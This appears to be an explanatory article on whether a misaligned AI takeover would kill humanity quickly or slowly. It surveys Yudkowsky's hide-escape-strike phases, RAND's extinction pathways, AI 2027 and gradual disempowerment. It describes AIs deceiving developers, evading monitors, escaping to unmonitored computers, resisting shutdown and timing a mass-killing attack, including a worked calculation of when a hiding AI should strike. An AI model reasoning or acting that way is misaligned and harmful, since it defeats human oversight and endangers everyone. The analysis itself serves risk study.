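# Would a misaligned AI kill humanity quickly or slowly, and how much does suffering before death count in AI risk?

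## What do "quickly" and "slowly" mean here?

Some researchers expect that an artificial intelligence (AI) much more capable than people, pursuing goals its developers never intended, would take control of the world, and that most or all of humanity would die. They disagree about whether people would notice nothing until the moment of death or live through years of harm from war, shortages or a long loss of control over the systems that keep them alive.

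A *misaligned AI* (some authors write "unaligned") is an AI whose goals conflict with what its developers intended. *Superintelligence* means an AI far more capable than the best humans at nearly every mental task. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose 2014 book *Superintelligence* shaped much of this debate, told Coda Story that such a system would exceed human capacities in all fields, including common sense and general wisdom. A *takeover* is the seizure of effectively all power from humans by misaligned AIs, whether or not anyone dies. Usage varies a little. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, a paper from the research organisation Forethought, describes the risk of AI takeover as the risk that advanced AI might be misaligned and able to overpower humanity, which leaves open what happens to people afterwards.

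The usual argument for expecting deaths does not depend on the AI hating anyone. *Nick Bostrom's "Superintelligence"*, a university reconstruction of the book's central argument, presents its premises as separate theses. A system's capability does not determine its goal, so a brilliant AI could pursue something that people would find pointless. Whatever its goal, it would usually benefit from staying switched on and from having more energy, materials and computing hardware (the *instrumental convergence* thesis). And a superintelligence could take control of any resource on Earth. Humans could then get in its way by occupying land and using energy that it could put to other work, or by trying to shut it down.

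Saying that an AI "wants" resources is shorthand for this pattern of behaviour. In *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) accept that resources and continued operation could become useful to a system that has neither as a final goal. They add that this depends on the system and its constraints, and that it does not follow that every capable AI must seek power.

### Three phases of a takeover

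A takeover has three phases, and each can take a different amount of time. In the *covert phase*, the AI prepares without anyone noticing. The *overt phase* runs from the first visible hostile act until the AI has secure control. The *aftermath* runs from then until the last human dies, or without end if people survive.

An invented timeline shows how far apart these can be. In December 2039, a company's AI goes from about human ability to superintelligence in three weeks. Researchers call this growth in capability *takeoff*. The company puts the AI to work in January 2040, unaware that it is misaligned. For six years it does its job well, and governments give it control of factories, power grids and weapons. In January 2046 it openly turns on them. Nine days later, a tenth of humanity is dead and no army can dislodge it. The AI leaves the survivors alone at first, then takes over farmland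 and water as its industry grows, and the last person dies in January 2086.

| Clock | Starts | Stops | Length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Takeoff | AI reaches about human level | AI becomes superintelligent | 3 weeks |
| Covert phase | AI begins to prepare unnoticed | First visible hostile act | 6 years |
| Overt phase | First visible hostile act | AI's control is secure | 9 days |
| Aftermath | AI's control is secure | Last human death | 40 years |

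This takeover is fast if you time the attack but slow if you time the extinction. Individual people also live through it for different lengths of time. A soldier who dies in the first hour goes through very little, while a child who is five in 2046 could live to forty-five in a world that keeps getting worse. If the AI instead killed everyone on the ninth day, the covert and overt phases would be the same, but there would be no aftermath.

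Published accounts vary along the same lines. *Superintelligence 8*, a reading-group guide to Bostrom's book, summarises his account. The AI first improves itself, then makes a robust long-term plan, pretends to be nice and escapes human control if it needs to. It acts in the open only after that, "perhaps killing the humans at the outset" to remove opposition. If it does, nearly all the deaths occur in the overt phase and there is almost no aftermath.

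The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, in *A rogue superintelligence could wait decades before striking*, describes a longer covert phase. He argues that an AI that does not age loses little by waiting, and that people would meanwhile come to depend on it for infrastructure, security and even essential decisions. Resistance would be negligible by the time it struck. If he is right, a long covert phase makes a short overt one more likely, so this kind of "slow" scenario could still feel instantaneous to the people in it.

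The best-known quick scenario is also compatible with years of preparation, and may even require them. The AI-risk researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky wrote in 2022 that losing a conflict with a powerful enough system would be at least as deadly as everyone on Earth falling dead "within the same second", which is a claim about the overt phase. AI Impacts, a research group, replies that an AI which killed everyone today would doom itself, because humans run the power plants and make the replacement parts, and the specialised chips that AI runs on last only about five to seven years. An AI with long-term goals would therefore need its own working supply chain first. If it built and tested one before attacking, the covert phase would be longer and humans would have more to detect. If it attacked earlier, it would have to keep skilled people alive and working, so the extra time would come in the aftermath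 instead.

*A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (2025) includes a story in which humanity is exterminated some time after a war. Two AI systems announce themselves as the new government, and a minority of humanity, between a few percent and just under half, accepts them. A global war between those who accept and those who refuse kills a large portion of humanity. The survivors live pleasantly under AI control. The systems keep them entertained, and many fall in love with AIs whose function is to placate them. Once the economy no longer needs human workers, the AIs begin to harvest living things, including people, for materials and fuel. The remaining people do not notice the shift towards extermination.

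### Takeoff speed and takeover speed

Much of the writing on "fast" and "slow" AI scenarios is about takeoff, which is separate from how long a takeover lasts. Owen Cotton-Barratt and Toby Ord, in a piece for Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, call takeoff fast if it happens over months, weeks or days, and slow if it takes years or decades.

Ajeya Cotra, who writes about AI forecasting on the blog Planned Obsolescence, prefers to measure the speed of AI takeoff in a way that people outside the AI companies could see. Her measure is how many years of progress, at the old human pace, fields such as batteries, materials and robotics would make in one calendar year once AI can do all the intellectual work of their scientists and engineers. On the fast view, AI that automates AI research improves itself until it is vastly superhuman within months, and needs only months, weeks or days more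 to create technologies that would have taken humans centuries. On the slow view, the feedback loop also requires machines to take over the physical work behind AI, so growth is more gradual, but the world still becomes unrecognisable within years. Cotra suspects that most people who doubt the danger expect no takeoff at all.

"Slow takeoff" is also ambiguous because many people use it to mean a smooth takeoff, without sudden jumps. *"Slow" takeoff is a terrible term for "maybe even faster takeoff, actually"* objects to this usage because a smooth takeoff might finish at an earlier date than a sharp one. In a smooth takeoff, AI would help build better AI throughout, while in a sharp takeoff that help arrives only towards the end.

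In the invented timeline, the takeoff lasts three weeks and the preparation for takeover lasts six years. It would be just as coherent for AI to improve steadily over fifteen years, while companies and armies adopt it everywhere, and then seize control in one afternoon. But the two speeds influence each other. Cotra points out that if a six-month lead in AI translated into a lead of centuries in weapons technology, whoever held it could probably impose its will on everyone else. An AI with that lead could expect a short overt phase, though it could also wait, as Yampolskiy's AI would.

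Authors nonetheless tend to pair fast takeoff with sudden takeover. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) lists Yudkowsky, Bostrom and Ord among those who describe AI seizing control rapidly. It contrasts them with work by Kasirzadeh and by Kulveit and colleagues, including the idea of *gradual disempowerment*, in which people lose influence bit by bit as AI takes over what they used to do. Gradual disempowerment also fits the three phases less neatly. If there is never a first hostile act, the overt phase never begins, and the only date left to identify is the one after which people could no longer have reversed the process.

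### Four outcomes

People who fear that AI will "destroy the Earth" may mean any of four outcomes, none of which requires the planet to break apart.

If 99 percent of about eight billion people died, 80 million would remain, roughly the population of Germany. Whether those survivors could rebuild is a further question. Sienicki and Sienicki treat it separately as irreversible civilisational collapse, in which humans may remain alive but permanently lose the capacity for a viable future.

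Human extinction means that nobody is left. Sienicki and Sienicki insist that getting from mass death to extinction needs its own argument for why intervention, survival and adaptation would all fail, because people live in widely scattered places and different circumstances, and some could adapt even to a severe disaster. Sienicki and Sienicki also distinguish extinction from the loss of the ability to have children. The youngest members of a population that can no longer reproduce could die of old age many decades later, so extinction could in principle happen with very few violent deaths.

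Humans could go extinct without the destruction of the biosphere, which is all life on Earth. A disease that killed only humans would leave forests and oceans much as they were. An AI that covered the land with its own industry would destroy people and the biosphere together, as the harvesting does in the story of the two AI governments.

Disempowerment with survivors is a takeover in which people live on but have no say over the future. Sienicki and Sienicki count it as an existential catastrophe only if the loss is permanent, and they allow that it might coincide with material prosperity. Under the definition given above, it counts as a complete takeover, possibly with no deaths.

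Writers conflate loss of control with extinction even when they know the two differ. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) uses the label "extinction doctrine" for the view that humanity will lose control of superintelligence, though it acknowledges that the human species survives in some of the scenarios it groups under that label. It justifies the label on the grounds that extinction is the outcome the view's proponents predict most often. The label is too coarse for a question about how people die and after how long, because some of the people it covers expect no mass death.

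### Suffering before death

*Suffering before death* is what people alive at the time go through between the start of the harm and their deaths. It includes pain, illness, hunger, fear, and grief for people who die sooner. It does not include the loss of life itself. Someone who dies without warning at twenty may lose sixty years of life without suffering beforehand.

The number of people alive and the time they have left limit the total suffering before death. If eight billion people suffered for one week and then died, the total would be about 150 million person-years. If they suffered for forty years before dying, it would be 320 billion, some two thousand times as much for the same number of deaths. These figures are upper limits, and a long aftermath may involve far less suffering. In the *Taxonomy* story, for example, the placated survivors live in comfort.

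An *s-risk* (short for suffering risk) is a risk of suffering on a scale far beyond anything in history. This suffering would usually be long-lasting and often involve minds that do not yet exist, so the number of people alive today does not limit its scale.

### What kind of evidence there is

Superintelligence does not exist and nobody has observed a takeover, so researchers rely on scenarios, expert judgement, and reasoning about how a capable system would behave. The computer scientist Ernest Davis, in a review that the reading-group guide quotes, disputes one of Bostrom's starting assumptions, that a large gain in intelligence must bring a correspondingly large gain in power. Bostrom compares the gap between a superintelligent machine and a person to the gap between a person and a mouse. Davis asks what follows if it is more like the gap between an elephant and a mouse, since elephants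 have much bigger brains than mice but do not dominate other species. If Davis is right, the overt phase might be long and contested, or the AI might lose.

Forecasters struggle even with the much easier question of when AI will do most economically valuable work at least as well as people. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) reviewed predictions of that date in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a report for the research organisation RAND. Forecasters can draw on trends in computing power and investment, but they have no stock of settled predictions to check their accuracy against, and people with similar training often reach very different conclusions from the same data. Sarma and colleagues advise planners to use such forecasts as scenarios to prepare for. Figures such as "one second" or "forty years" call for even more caution because they describe a later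 and stranger event.

Sienicki and Sienicki, who decline to estimate any probability of extinction, add that evidence for one step in a chain of events does not automatically support the whole chain. For instance, proof that an AI could deceive its developers for years would help us understand the covert phase, but it would not show whether people then died in a second, over forty years, or not at all.

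## Why do some researchers expect everyone to die at once?

The best-known case for a death too fast to notice comes from Eliezer Yudkowsky. It starts from a written discussion he had in September 2021 with Jaan Tallinn, a founding engineer of Skype who funds research on AI risk. Tallinn gave some weight to what he called "slow motion doom", in which a superintelligence is patient about taking over. He was thinking of AlphaGo, the program that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016. Its training rewarded winning but gave no bonus for winning quickly. Tallinn suggested that a superintelligence with the same approach might first send probes towards distant galaxies and deal with the solar system later.

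Yudkowsky agreed that the AI would act to maximise its chance of winning, but he thought this made a sudden attack more likely. Surviving humans could build a second superintelligence that might threaten the first, and killing them would take very little effort, though others doubt that an AI would bother to kill people at all. The AI would therefore stay hidden while its chance of success rose from 90 percent to 99 percent to 99.9999 percent. It would strike only when waiting longer no longer helped, and it would choose a method that left nobody able to respond.

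On this view, the AI would kill everyone at once so that nobody had time to respond. Even if it had read everything on the internet, it could not rule out a plan that somebody had never written down. If the deaths were spread over an hour, someone might carry out such a plan. Yudkowsky wrote that to people it would look as though nothing was happening until everyone died within about three seconds. Their deaths might already have been inevitable for a week.

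Tallinn wondered whether people could use their ability to build a rival AI as leverage. Yudkowsky thought a superintelligence would see through a bluff, so the threat would have to be real. He also thought that it could secretly prepare a first strike, and that people couldn't check whether it would keep a promise once they could no longer threaten it. If he is right, no ultimatum or negotiation would come before the attack.

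### From visible plotting to the attack

Yudkowsky divides the story into five phases. In the first, *overt plotting*, the AI has realised that it could achieve more by taking over its surroundings, but not that it should hide this, so its operators can see it scheming. Yudkowsky thinks it more likely than not that an AI would reach these two realisations in that order, which would give people a warning. He expects the operators to waste it. They might explain the behaviour away, or train the AI until the visible scheming stopped and then assume they had fixed the problem.

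The *hiding and biding* phase starts when the AI can predict how its operators would react to its actions. It behaves well while it becomes more capable. In the *escape* phase, it copies itself, or an improved successor, to computers that nobody is monitoring. Yudkowsky expects a capable AI to delay escaping until it is very confident of success, though one that expected its developers to erase it might try early and get caught. In the *doomed* phase, the AI already has a more than 90 percent chance of winning but waits for better odds. It attacks in the *terminal* phase.

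Despite its name, overt plotting comes before the covert phase of the takeover. The covert phase consists of hiding, escape and the doomed phase, and has no fixed length in the argument. The overt phase lasts seconds, and no human survives it. Yudkowsky adds that events could happen in a different order. If a company gave its AI all the computing power it could afford and connected it to protein-making equipment, the AI could attack without ever copying itself elsewhere.

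An AI might not be able to hide for long enough. Kraus (2025), in *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*, points out that cheap language models could continuously review a more capable AI's memory, outputs and emails for signs of malice. Yudkowsky answers that developers would then train the AI not to produce whatever the monitors flagged, which could remove only the plans that monitors can detect. Training on human writing would also teach the AI how people read each other's intentions. His answer assumes that developers train against their monitors. If they kept some monitors out of training, they would retain an independent check, at least until the AI learned to predict that one too.

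Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) reports the 2026 International AI Safety Report's conclusion that today's AI cannot cause humanity to lose control. It lists the abilities that would have to improve, including planning over long periods, evading oversight, gaining access to real-world systems and resisting shutdown. It also notes that some AI agents have already acted maliciously on their own.

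### A lower bound on how badly people lose

Yudkowsky offers this attack as a lower bound on how badly people should expect to lose, not as an exact prediction. He argues that if a human can think of a plan that would achieve the AI's goal, a far more capable AI should do at least as well, unless the human is wrong about whether the plan would work. He also suspects his own scenarios are too tidy, since real events might start earlier and be more chaotic than he can foresee.

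The bound is on how well the AI achieves its own goals, so it doesn't limit how long people take to die. An AI might choose a plan that needed fewer resources and was just as certain to succeed, even if the deaths took a month. Simultaneous death follows only if speed reduces the AI's risk of failure. Speed would reduce that risk if survivors could still interfere, but it would matter much less if the AI had already taken away their computers, weapons and means of communication.

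In 2022 Yudkowsky published a more concrete version, in which an AI with internet access emails commercial laboratories to order custom proteins. It then bribes or persuades someone to mix them who does not know they are dealing with an AI. The mixture forms a tiny factory, which builds microscopic machines that copy themselves using sunlight and elements from the air. Winds carry the machines around the world, they enter people's bloodstreams unnoticed, and a timer sets them all off at the same time.

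That version appeared in Yudkowsky's long list of reasons to expect AI to kill everyone. Much of the list concerns the lack of a second chance. Engineers usually learn from failures, but Yudkowsky argued that no one would survive to learn from the first serious failure of an AI able to kill everyone. He also argued that tests on weaker systems could miss problems that appear only in stronger ones.

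### When would the AI stop waiting?

Suppose that an AI's goals benefit from every galaxy it can reach. The expansion of the universe carries galaxies out of reach all the time, so each week of delay costs the AI a share of what it could have had. It should keep waiting as long as

*gain in the probability of success this week > share of reachable galaxies lost this week.*

Strictly, the AI multiplies its probability of success by the number of galaxies it could reach, and compares the result for acting now with the result for waiting a week. The simpler rule is a close approximation when success is already almost certain.

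Ord (2021), in *The Edges of Our Universe*, calculates how fast galaxies are moving out of reach. A signal sent from Earth today at the speed of light could eventually reach anything now within 16.5 billion light years, a region with about 20 billion galaxies. (Tallinn spoke of the Hubble volume, which is slightly smaller and does not mark the limit of what anyone can reach.) The region shrinks by about one part in five billion a year, or 3.8 parts in a trillion a week. The proportion lost each year is almost the same for any spacecraft that travels at more than 2 percent of the speed of light, so the speed of the AI's probes matters little. These figures assume the standard cosmological model, in which the universe's expansion keeps accelerating.

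If an AI's chance of failure starts at one in a million and halves every week, the first week of waiting raises its chance of success by five in ten million, more than 100,000 times the loss from the delay. The seventeenth week adds 7.6 in a trillion, about twice the loss. The eighteenth would add 3.8 in a trillion, almost exactly equal to the loss. So the AI waits about 17 weeks and then strikes, with a chance of failure of roughly eight in a trillion.

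On these numbers, the loss of reachable galaxies gives an AI hardly any reason to hurry. Ord makes the same point about a human civilisation, which could justify a year's delay if it improved the chance of success by one part in five billion. Losing one percent of the reachable universe would take about 50 million years, so an AI with a one percent chance of failure could spend nearly all of that time removing the risk and still gain from the delay.

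Other pressures are much stronger. Yudkowsky acknowledged that if people were about to switch on a competing superintelligence, this danger would outweigh the lost galaxies and the AI would act sooner. In his 2022 list, he supposes that two years after one developer can build an AI capable of destroying the world, five others can too. That is an average of one newcomer every five months, or a chance of just under 5 percent each week. An AI could also be impatient, meaning that its goals give less weight to later results. The table applies the same rule to invented examples of each pressure, assuming that an AI beaten by a rival loses everything.

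| Reason not to wait | Cost per week | Strikes once its chance of failure is below | Wait if failure starts at 1 in a million | Wait if failure starts at 1 in 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Receding galaxies only | 3.8 in a trillion | 7.7 in a trillion | 17 weeks | 34 weeks |
| Slight risk of a rival | 1 in 10 million | 2 in 10 million | 3 weeks | 19 weeks |
| Values results 5% less for each year of delay | about 1 in 1,000 | about 1 in 500 | None | 6 weeks |
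| A new rival every five months | about 1 in 20 | about 1 in 11 | None | 1 week |

The bottom row is a problem for the quick-death scenario. A near-perfect strike requires an AI with overwhelming ability and time to prepare, and competition between developers takes away that time. An AI that attacks with a one-in-eleven chance of failure could leave millions of survivors and start a war. It might instead secretly sabotage rival projects, which would restore its reason to wait but also give people more signs to notice. Another generous assumption is that the chance of failure halves every week. Waiting does not remove every risk, and under the rule, the AI strikes once the chance of failure stops falling, whatever risk is left.

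### Is the technology possible?

People who reject this scenario usually do so because they make different predictions, and rarely because they care less about extinction. In *Why They Disagree*, Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026) used several language models to break down guests' arguments on the Lex Fridman podcast, including 209 conclusions about existential risk. Optimists and pessimists differed mainly in their forecasts and in their beliefs about cause and effect. For instance, the AI researchers Yann LeCun and Roman Yampolskiy agreed about the current state of the technology and about how bad extinction would be, but disagreed about how fast AI would improve and whether people could recover from a failure.

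LeCun also argued that breakthroughs spread quickly through the industry, so no single actor would keep a decisive advantage. Yudkowsky expects them to spread quickly too, but concludes from this that more and more developers would be able to build a system that kills everyone.

The 2022 attack requires self-replicating machines on the scale of bacteria, which nobody has engineered from scratch. Yudkowsky cites detailed analyses of what such machines could physically do. He also recalls critics who doubted that even a superintelligence could predict how proteins fold. He heard that doubt less often after AlphaFold 2, an AI system from Google DeepMind, made great progress on the problem.

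AlphaFold 2 is good evidence that AI can solve some scientific problems with far less computation than people expected. But predicting the shape of a protein is only a small part of what the attack needs. The AI would have to design molecules that assemble themselves into a working factory. The factory's products would have to survive outdoors, multiply, enter billions of bodies without causing symptoms and then kill reliably. Even if physics allows all of this, getting it right might take years of experiments.

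Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, the president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, address this problem in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. According to Kraus's review, they answer that a superintelligence would run advanced simulations, learn as much as possible from existing data, use its first experiments to build faster laboratories, and design its technology with wide margins for error. Kraus accepts that this could speed up research enormously, but he doubts that it would make self-replicating factories easy to build, especially for an AI that was only moderately superhuman.

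Secrecy makes the engineering harder. If an AI tested its machines in the open air, a failed test could alert people. If it skipped the tests, it would have to rely on simulations for its only attempt. The 17-week example leaves out this difficulty because it starts with an AI that already has only a one-in-a-million chance of failure. Most of the uncertainty is about whether an AI could ever make failure that unlikely.

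### Who would keep the power on?

In a Noema essay written when GPT-4 was among the leading models, Richards, Agüera y Arcas and colleagues give a more detailed version of AI Impacts' objection that an AI still needs people to keep it running. Before an AI could safely kill everyone, they argue, mining, shipping, power plants, chip factories, data centres, internet cables and the supply chains that connect them would all have to run without human workers. Until then, they argue, a superintelligence would recognise that it depends on people and try to preserve them, much as people have reason to preserve the plants that make their oxygen. They expect full automation to take a long time because robotics advances more slowly than software, and they think each major step would give people a chance to intervene.

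The simplest reply is that a powerful enough AI would build its own industry. Yudkowsky's microscopic machines would run on sunlight and air, so they would not need a power grid or mines. This reply works only if such machines are feasible, so it is open to the previous objection.

Another reply is that the AI would depend on human-run industry at first and would wait until it no longer did. By waiting ten years, it would lose about two billionths of the reachable universe. Meanwhile, companies would have commercial reasons to automate mines, factories and power plants, and a steady record of good service from AI would make each step look like progress. The chances to intervene that Richards and colleagues describe would help only if people saw a reason to use them. On this account, the AI's dependence on human-run industry would protect people for a while, but everyone could still die within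 seconds when the AI acted.

The AI might not need to automate the whole economy. After a takeover it would no longer have customers, so it would need only enough power and maintenance for its own hardware. If robots could run a few power stations and data centres, the AI could kill everyone and then have several years to build its first chip factory before its existing chips wore out. Running those facilities is far beyond what robots can do now, but it is much less than Richards and colleagues say the AI would need.

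An AI with rivals has good reason not to wait. It might have to seize power early and keep skilled workers alive, in which case it could not kill everyone at once.

### How do you reach everyone?

The 2025 RAND study *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence* examined whether an AI could kill all humans, given how widely scattered they are, but not whether it would try. Its lead author, Michael Vermeer, explains the approach in the Scientific American article *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*. He and two colleagues started from the hypothesis that nobody could describe a scenario in which AI is conclusively an extinction threat, then looked for a counterexample in nuclear war, disease and climate change.

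Vermeer's team at RAND considered three ways in which AI might set off a nuclear war, according to The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025). A government could put AI into its chain of command, an AI could deceive the people in charge, or an AI could take control of the weapons without authorisation. None of these scenarios led to extinction. The team calculated that even if an AI launched all of the world's more than 12,000 warheads, it could not contaminate all usable farmland. The fires would also produce less ash than the impact that killed the dinosaurs, and enough people would probably survive to rebuild the population.

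RAND found extinction by disease harder to dismiss. A pathogen that killed 99.99 percent of people would leave more than 800,000 alive, and Vermeer thinks a few thousand could eventually restore the species. An attack would have to kill 99.99995 percent of eight billion people to leave only 4,000. The team concluded that a combination of pathogens could probably come close to killing everyone. The AI would still have to find the communities that had isolated themselves, after the pandemic had killed the workers who maintained the AI's infrastructure. RAND could neither show that this was a likely route to extinction nor rule it out.

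The third pathway came closest to refuting the hypothesis. Ordinary global warming would leave some places habitable, but a few hundred megatons of much more powerful greenhouse gases could make the whole planet uninhabitable. That is less than the mass of plastic people produce each year. The study calls this a true extinction threat, as quoted in The Sociable, though the researchers were unsure what AI would contribute. Somebody would have to manufacture the gases on an industrial scale and hide the work and its effects.

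According to Scientific American, an AI would need four things for any of these plans: the aim of causing extinction, control of the relevant physical systems, the ability to persuade people to help it and to hide what it was doing, and the ability to carry on without human support. Vermeer thinks somebody could plausibly build such an AI, perhaps unintentionally, but he does not think an AI could cause extinction by accident. An AI could make the task easier by combining methods, for example by using nuclear weapons against communities that had escaped a pandemic. A small surviving population would also be more vulnerable to the next natural disaster.

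None of the methods RAND examined would kill everyone in a second. Nuclear winter would kill largely through failed harvests, pandemics take time to spread, and greenhouse gases heat the planet gradually. If these are the best weapons available to an AI, the overt phase would last months or years, and many people would understand what was happening to them.

The Existential Risk Observatory, which campaigns to reduce such risks, objects in *Yes RAND, AI Could Really Cause Human Extinction* that a superintelligence need not limit itself to three methods people already know about. It also thinks RAND should have started with how an AI could gain control, since conquerors seldom kill a whole population to take power. The Netherlands, a country of nine million, surrendered in 1940 after the bombing of Rotterdam killed 1,150 people, or about one in every 8,000 inhabitants. (This excludes deaths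 in the days of fighting before the bombing.) An AI that had gained control could then cause extinction by any method, over any period.

A reader replied that this changes the subject, because RAND had chosen to study methods of killing, and control does not make nuclear weapons more lethal. The Observatory answered that a ruler can order some people to make weapons or to kill others, and that an AI in secure control would have billions of years to finish killing everyone. This answer is a good defence of the risk of extinction, but it does not support the claim that everyone would die quickly. If the AI takes control first and kills later, it no longer has to kill everyone at once to prevent resistance.

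RAND's pandemic fails to kill everyone because people notice it and isolate themselves. In Yudkowsky's scenario, machines would spread everywhere before causing any symptoms, so people would have no reason to isolate, and a timer would then kill researchers in Antarctica at the same time as everyone else. This again depends on whether the technology could reach all those people unnoticed. RAND's results are strong evidence against a quick extinction with known weapons, but they have little bearing on machines that nobody knows how to build.

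### Two later scenarios

Yudkowsky and Soares's book tells a slower story than the one from 2021. Its AI, called Sable, gets past its developers' safeguards, steals a copy of itself and runs it where nobody is watching. It gains access to biological laboratories and starts a pandemic. It becomes a true superintelligence only later, and then invents microscopic factories that copy themselves. Eventually it covers the Earth with power plants and solar panels and launches probes into space.

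The plague in this story lasts for years, as Kraus notes, and the takeover is still covert because nobody suspects that an AI caused the disease. People in the 2021 version live normally until the final seconds, whereas those in the book live through years of illness and bereavement before the AI needs to reveal itself. This is because Sable begins its campaign before it is able to kill everyone at once.

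Kraus finds the secrecy implausible. Sable can solve one of the hardest open problems in mathematics when its training ends, yet its developers do no serious safety testing. Intelligence agencies that detect its cyberattacks blame human hackers. Kraus expects job losses, autonomous weapons and perhaps AI-assisted terrorism to come before superintelligence, and he expects the world to respond to them. Other AI systems might also help people resist. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that humanity reacts badly to shocks, and that AIs people cannot reliably steer could cooperate with each other instead of helping people. Kraus thinks the claim about shocks would need a book of its own.

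*AI 2027*, a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander and colleagues published in April 2025, has an ending in which developers keep racing. In the autumn of 2027 a leading American company finds evidence that its most advanced AI is misaligned, but carries on for fear of losing to China. The AI designs a successor that is loyal to it. Over the next two years or so, governments come to rely on the new system, robots take over much of the economy, and the American and Chinese AIs secretly agree to cooperate under cover of a peace deal. In mid-2030 the resulting AI releases pathogens that infect almost everyone without symptoms, then triggers them. Most people die within hours, and drones kill the survivors.

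This plan avoids several objections to Yudkowsky's. The AI needs no microscopic factories, waits until robots can replace human workers, spreads the infection before anyone has reason to hide, and has machines that can search for people in bunkers. But it does need pathogens that can infect nearly everyone without causing symptoms until the chosen moment. The covert phase lasts two to three years, during which most people experience rapid economic change but no violence from the AI.

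Dying over a few hours would still involve far more suffering than dying in a few seconds. If eight billion people suffered for three seconds each, the total would be about 760 person-years. If they suffered for six hours each, it would be about 5.5 million person-years, and many would have time to watch their families die.

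## How could the harm stretch over years or decades?

In most of the slow scenarios, companies, governments and ordinary people hand work over to AI because it is cheaper or better. The harm comes from all of those decisions together, not from an AI that hides its intentions and then attacks, as in the sudden scenarios. Some of the slow scenarios could happen even if every AI did what its developers intended, so fixing misalignment would not be enough to prevent them.

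### Small harms that add up

Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, distinguishes between decisive and accumulative risk. A decisive risk is the risk of an abrupt, large-scale event that causes extinction or a decline from which humanity cannot recover. An accumulative risk builds up through smaller disruptions, each of which leaves society less able to absorb the next, until some trigger causes a collapse. The survey *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) adopts the same division and counts mass unemployment, the concentration of power and the loss of human abilities among the accumulative risks.

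Kasirzadeh follows these disruptions through the economy, politics and the military. A failure in one system spreads to others that depend on it, and feedback can make it worse. For example, a government that increases surveillance of its citizens might provoke resistance, respond with more surveillance, and so weaken its democratic institutions. Society may partly recover between shocks but still become more fragile overall.

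Her main example is a story set in 2040. Since the late 2020s, companies have adopted AI faster than workers could retrain, and nearly 40 percent of the jobs that existed before 2025 are gone. A universal basic income (a regular payment to everyone) has fallen short because companies resisted the taxes to fund it. Fake videos and personalised propaganda have made rational public debate almost impossible. Then an AI-driven cyberattack hits power grids on three continents. Billions lose electricity, markets crash, hospitals and communications fail, and regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

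In Kasirzadeh's story, people live through a decade or more of insecurity and distrust, which makes possible a crisis that could kill many of them quickly. She gives no general estimate of how long the build-up would take, and her story ends with a possibly irreversible collapse of civilisation, not with extinction.

She considers the objection that past civilisations collapsed without humanity dying out. She replies that the modern world is much more interconnected, as people saw when COVID-19 spread from one region and disrupted economies everywhere. Interconnection explains how a collapse could reach every continent, but not why nobody could rebuild afterwards. The communities that rely least on power grids and global trade would have the best chance of surviving.

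Another objection is that nobody could track or predict so many interacting harms. Kasirzadeh agrees that the complexity is real but sees it as a reason to monitor many parts of society for early warnings. This is a good argument for monitoring, but it doesn't give a probability. *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks* (2026) doesn't give one either. It applies the idea to everyday AI use, where influence could build up through repeated conversations that each seem harmless, and presents this scenario as an illustration, not as evidence that it happens.

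### When institutions no longer need people

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that economies and governments serve people as well as they do partly because people deliberately control them, through means such as voting, strikes and boycotts, and partly because these institutions need people. Companies need workers and customers, and governments need taxpayers, officials and soldiers. In the United States, pay for labour has stayed at around 60 percent of national income for over a century, and consumer spending is about 70 percent of it.

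AI could remove that need. A company that insists on human workers and oversight may lose to one that does not, because an AI can work without rest and its owner can run as many copies as the available computers allow. People would also have less reason to spend years learning a job that AI might soon take, and the resulting shortage of skilled workers would make replacing them more attractive. Kulveit and colleagues illustrate this with a simplified model in which wages rise in the early years of automation and collapse before AI can do every task, so rising pay would be poor evidence that workers were safe.

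The state changes in a similar way. If most tax revenue comes from AI companies, a government loses one of its reasons to educate citizens and listen to them. Kulveit and colleagues compare this to *rentier states*, which live on income such as oil revenue and so depend less on their people. The comparison has limits, since Norway has earned a great deal from oil and remained a democracy. But even a dictator today relies on human soldiers and police, who may refuse to fire on a crowd. Automated forces would remove that check, and AI surveillance could let a government stop a protest before it began. Elections might continue while politicians relied on AI to write the laws and explain them.

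People sometimes adopt ideologies that harm them, but a society that harms itself badly enough tends to fail, and the ideology fails with it. If AI systems spread such an ideology among themselves, it could survive the ruin of its human followers. In a milder version of this cultural harm, people have AI friends, therapists and romantic partners, and human art thrives but has little influence. Kulveit and colleagues compare this to many Indigenous cultures in North America, which in some ways are more expressive than ever but have little power within modern states.

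The losses can also speed each other up. Companies that profit from replacing workers can spend the money on lobbying and changing public opinion, which helps them replace more workers. Some remedies could make matters worse. If a government taxes AI companies and pays everyone an income, people can still buy food, but the government controls their livelihood and no longer relies on their work. If a government restricts harmful AI-made media, it gains more control over what citizens hear.

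Kulveit and colleagues give no dates. They think people's loss of influence could be effectively irreversible and "could plausibly lead to human extinction or similar outcomes", because keeping people alive and well takes a lot of resources that AI-run institutions might use for something else. Their case that people would lose influence is much more detailed than their case that everyone would die.

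### Whimper or bang?

In *What failure looks like* (2019), AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano describes two earlier versions of a slow catastrophe. He begins with the fact that machine learning works best on goals that are easy to measure. A police force, for instance, could train an AI to reduce the number of reported crimes. The AI might find that hiding failures and suppressing complaints works better than preventing crime. Investors could own shares in ever more profitable companies while AI advisers manipulated them into believing their money was changing the world.

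At first people would notice such problems and fix them. Later the system would become too complicated to fix without more AI, which would have measurable goals of its own. A country that slowed down would fall behind its rivals. Christiano expects that people really would get richer for a while, and that well-informed observers would disagree about whether anything was wrong. Eventually people would lose any real ability to influence society's direction. He calls this "going out with a whimper", and it does not require anyone to die.

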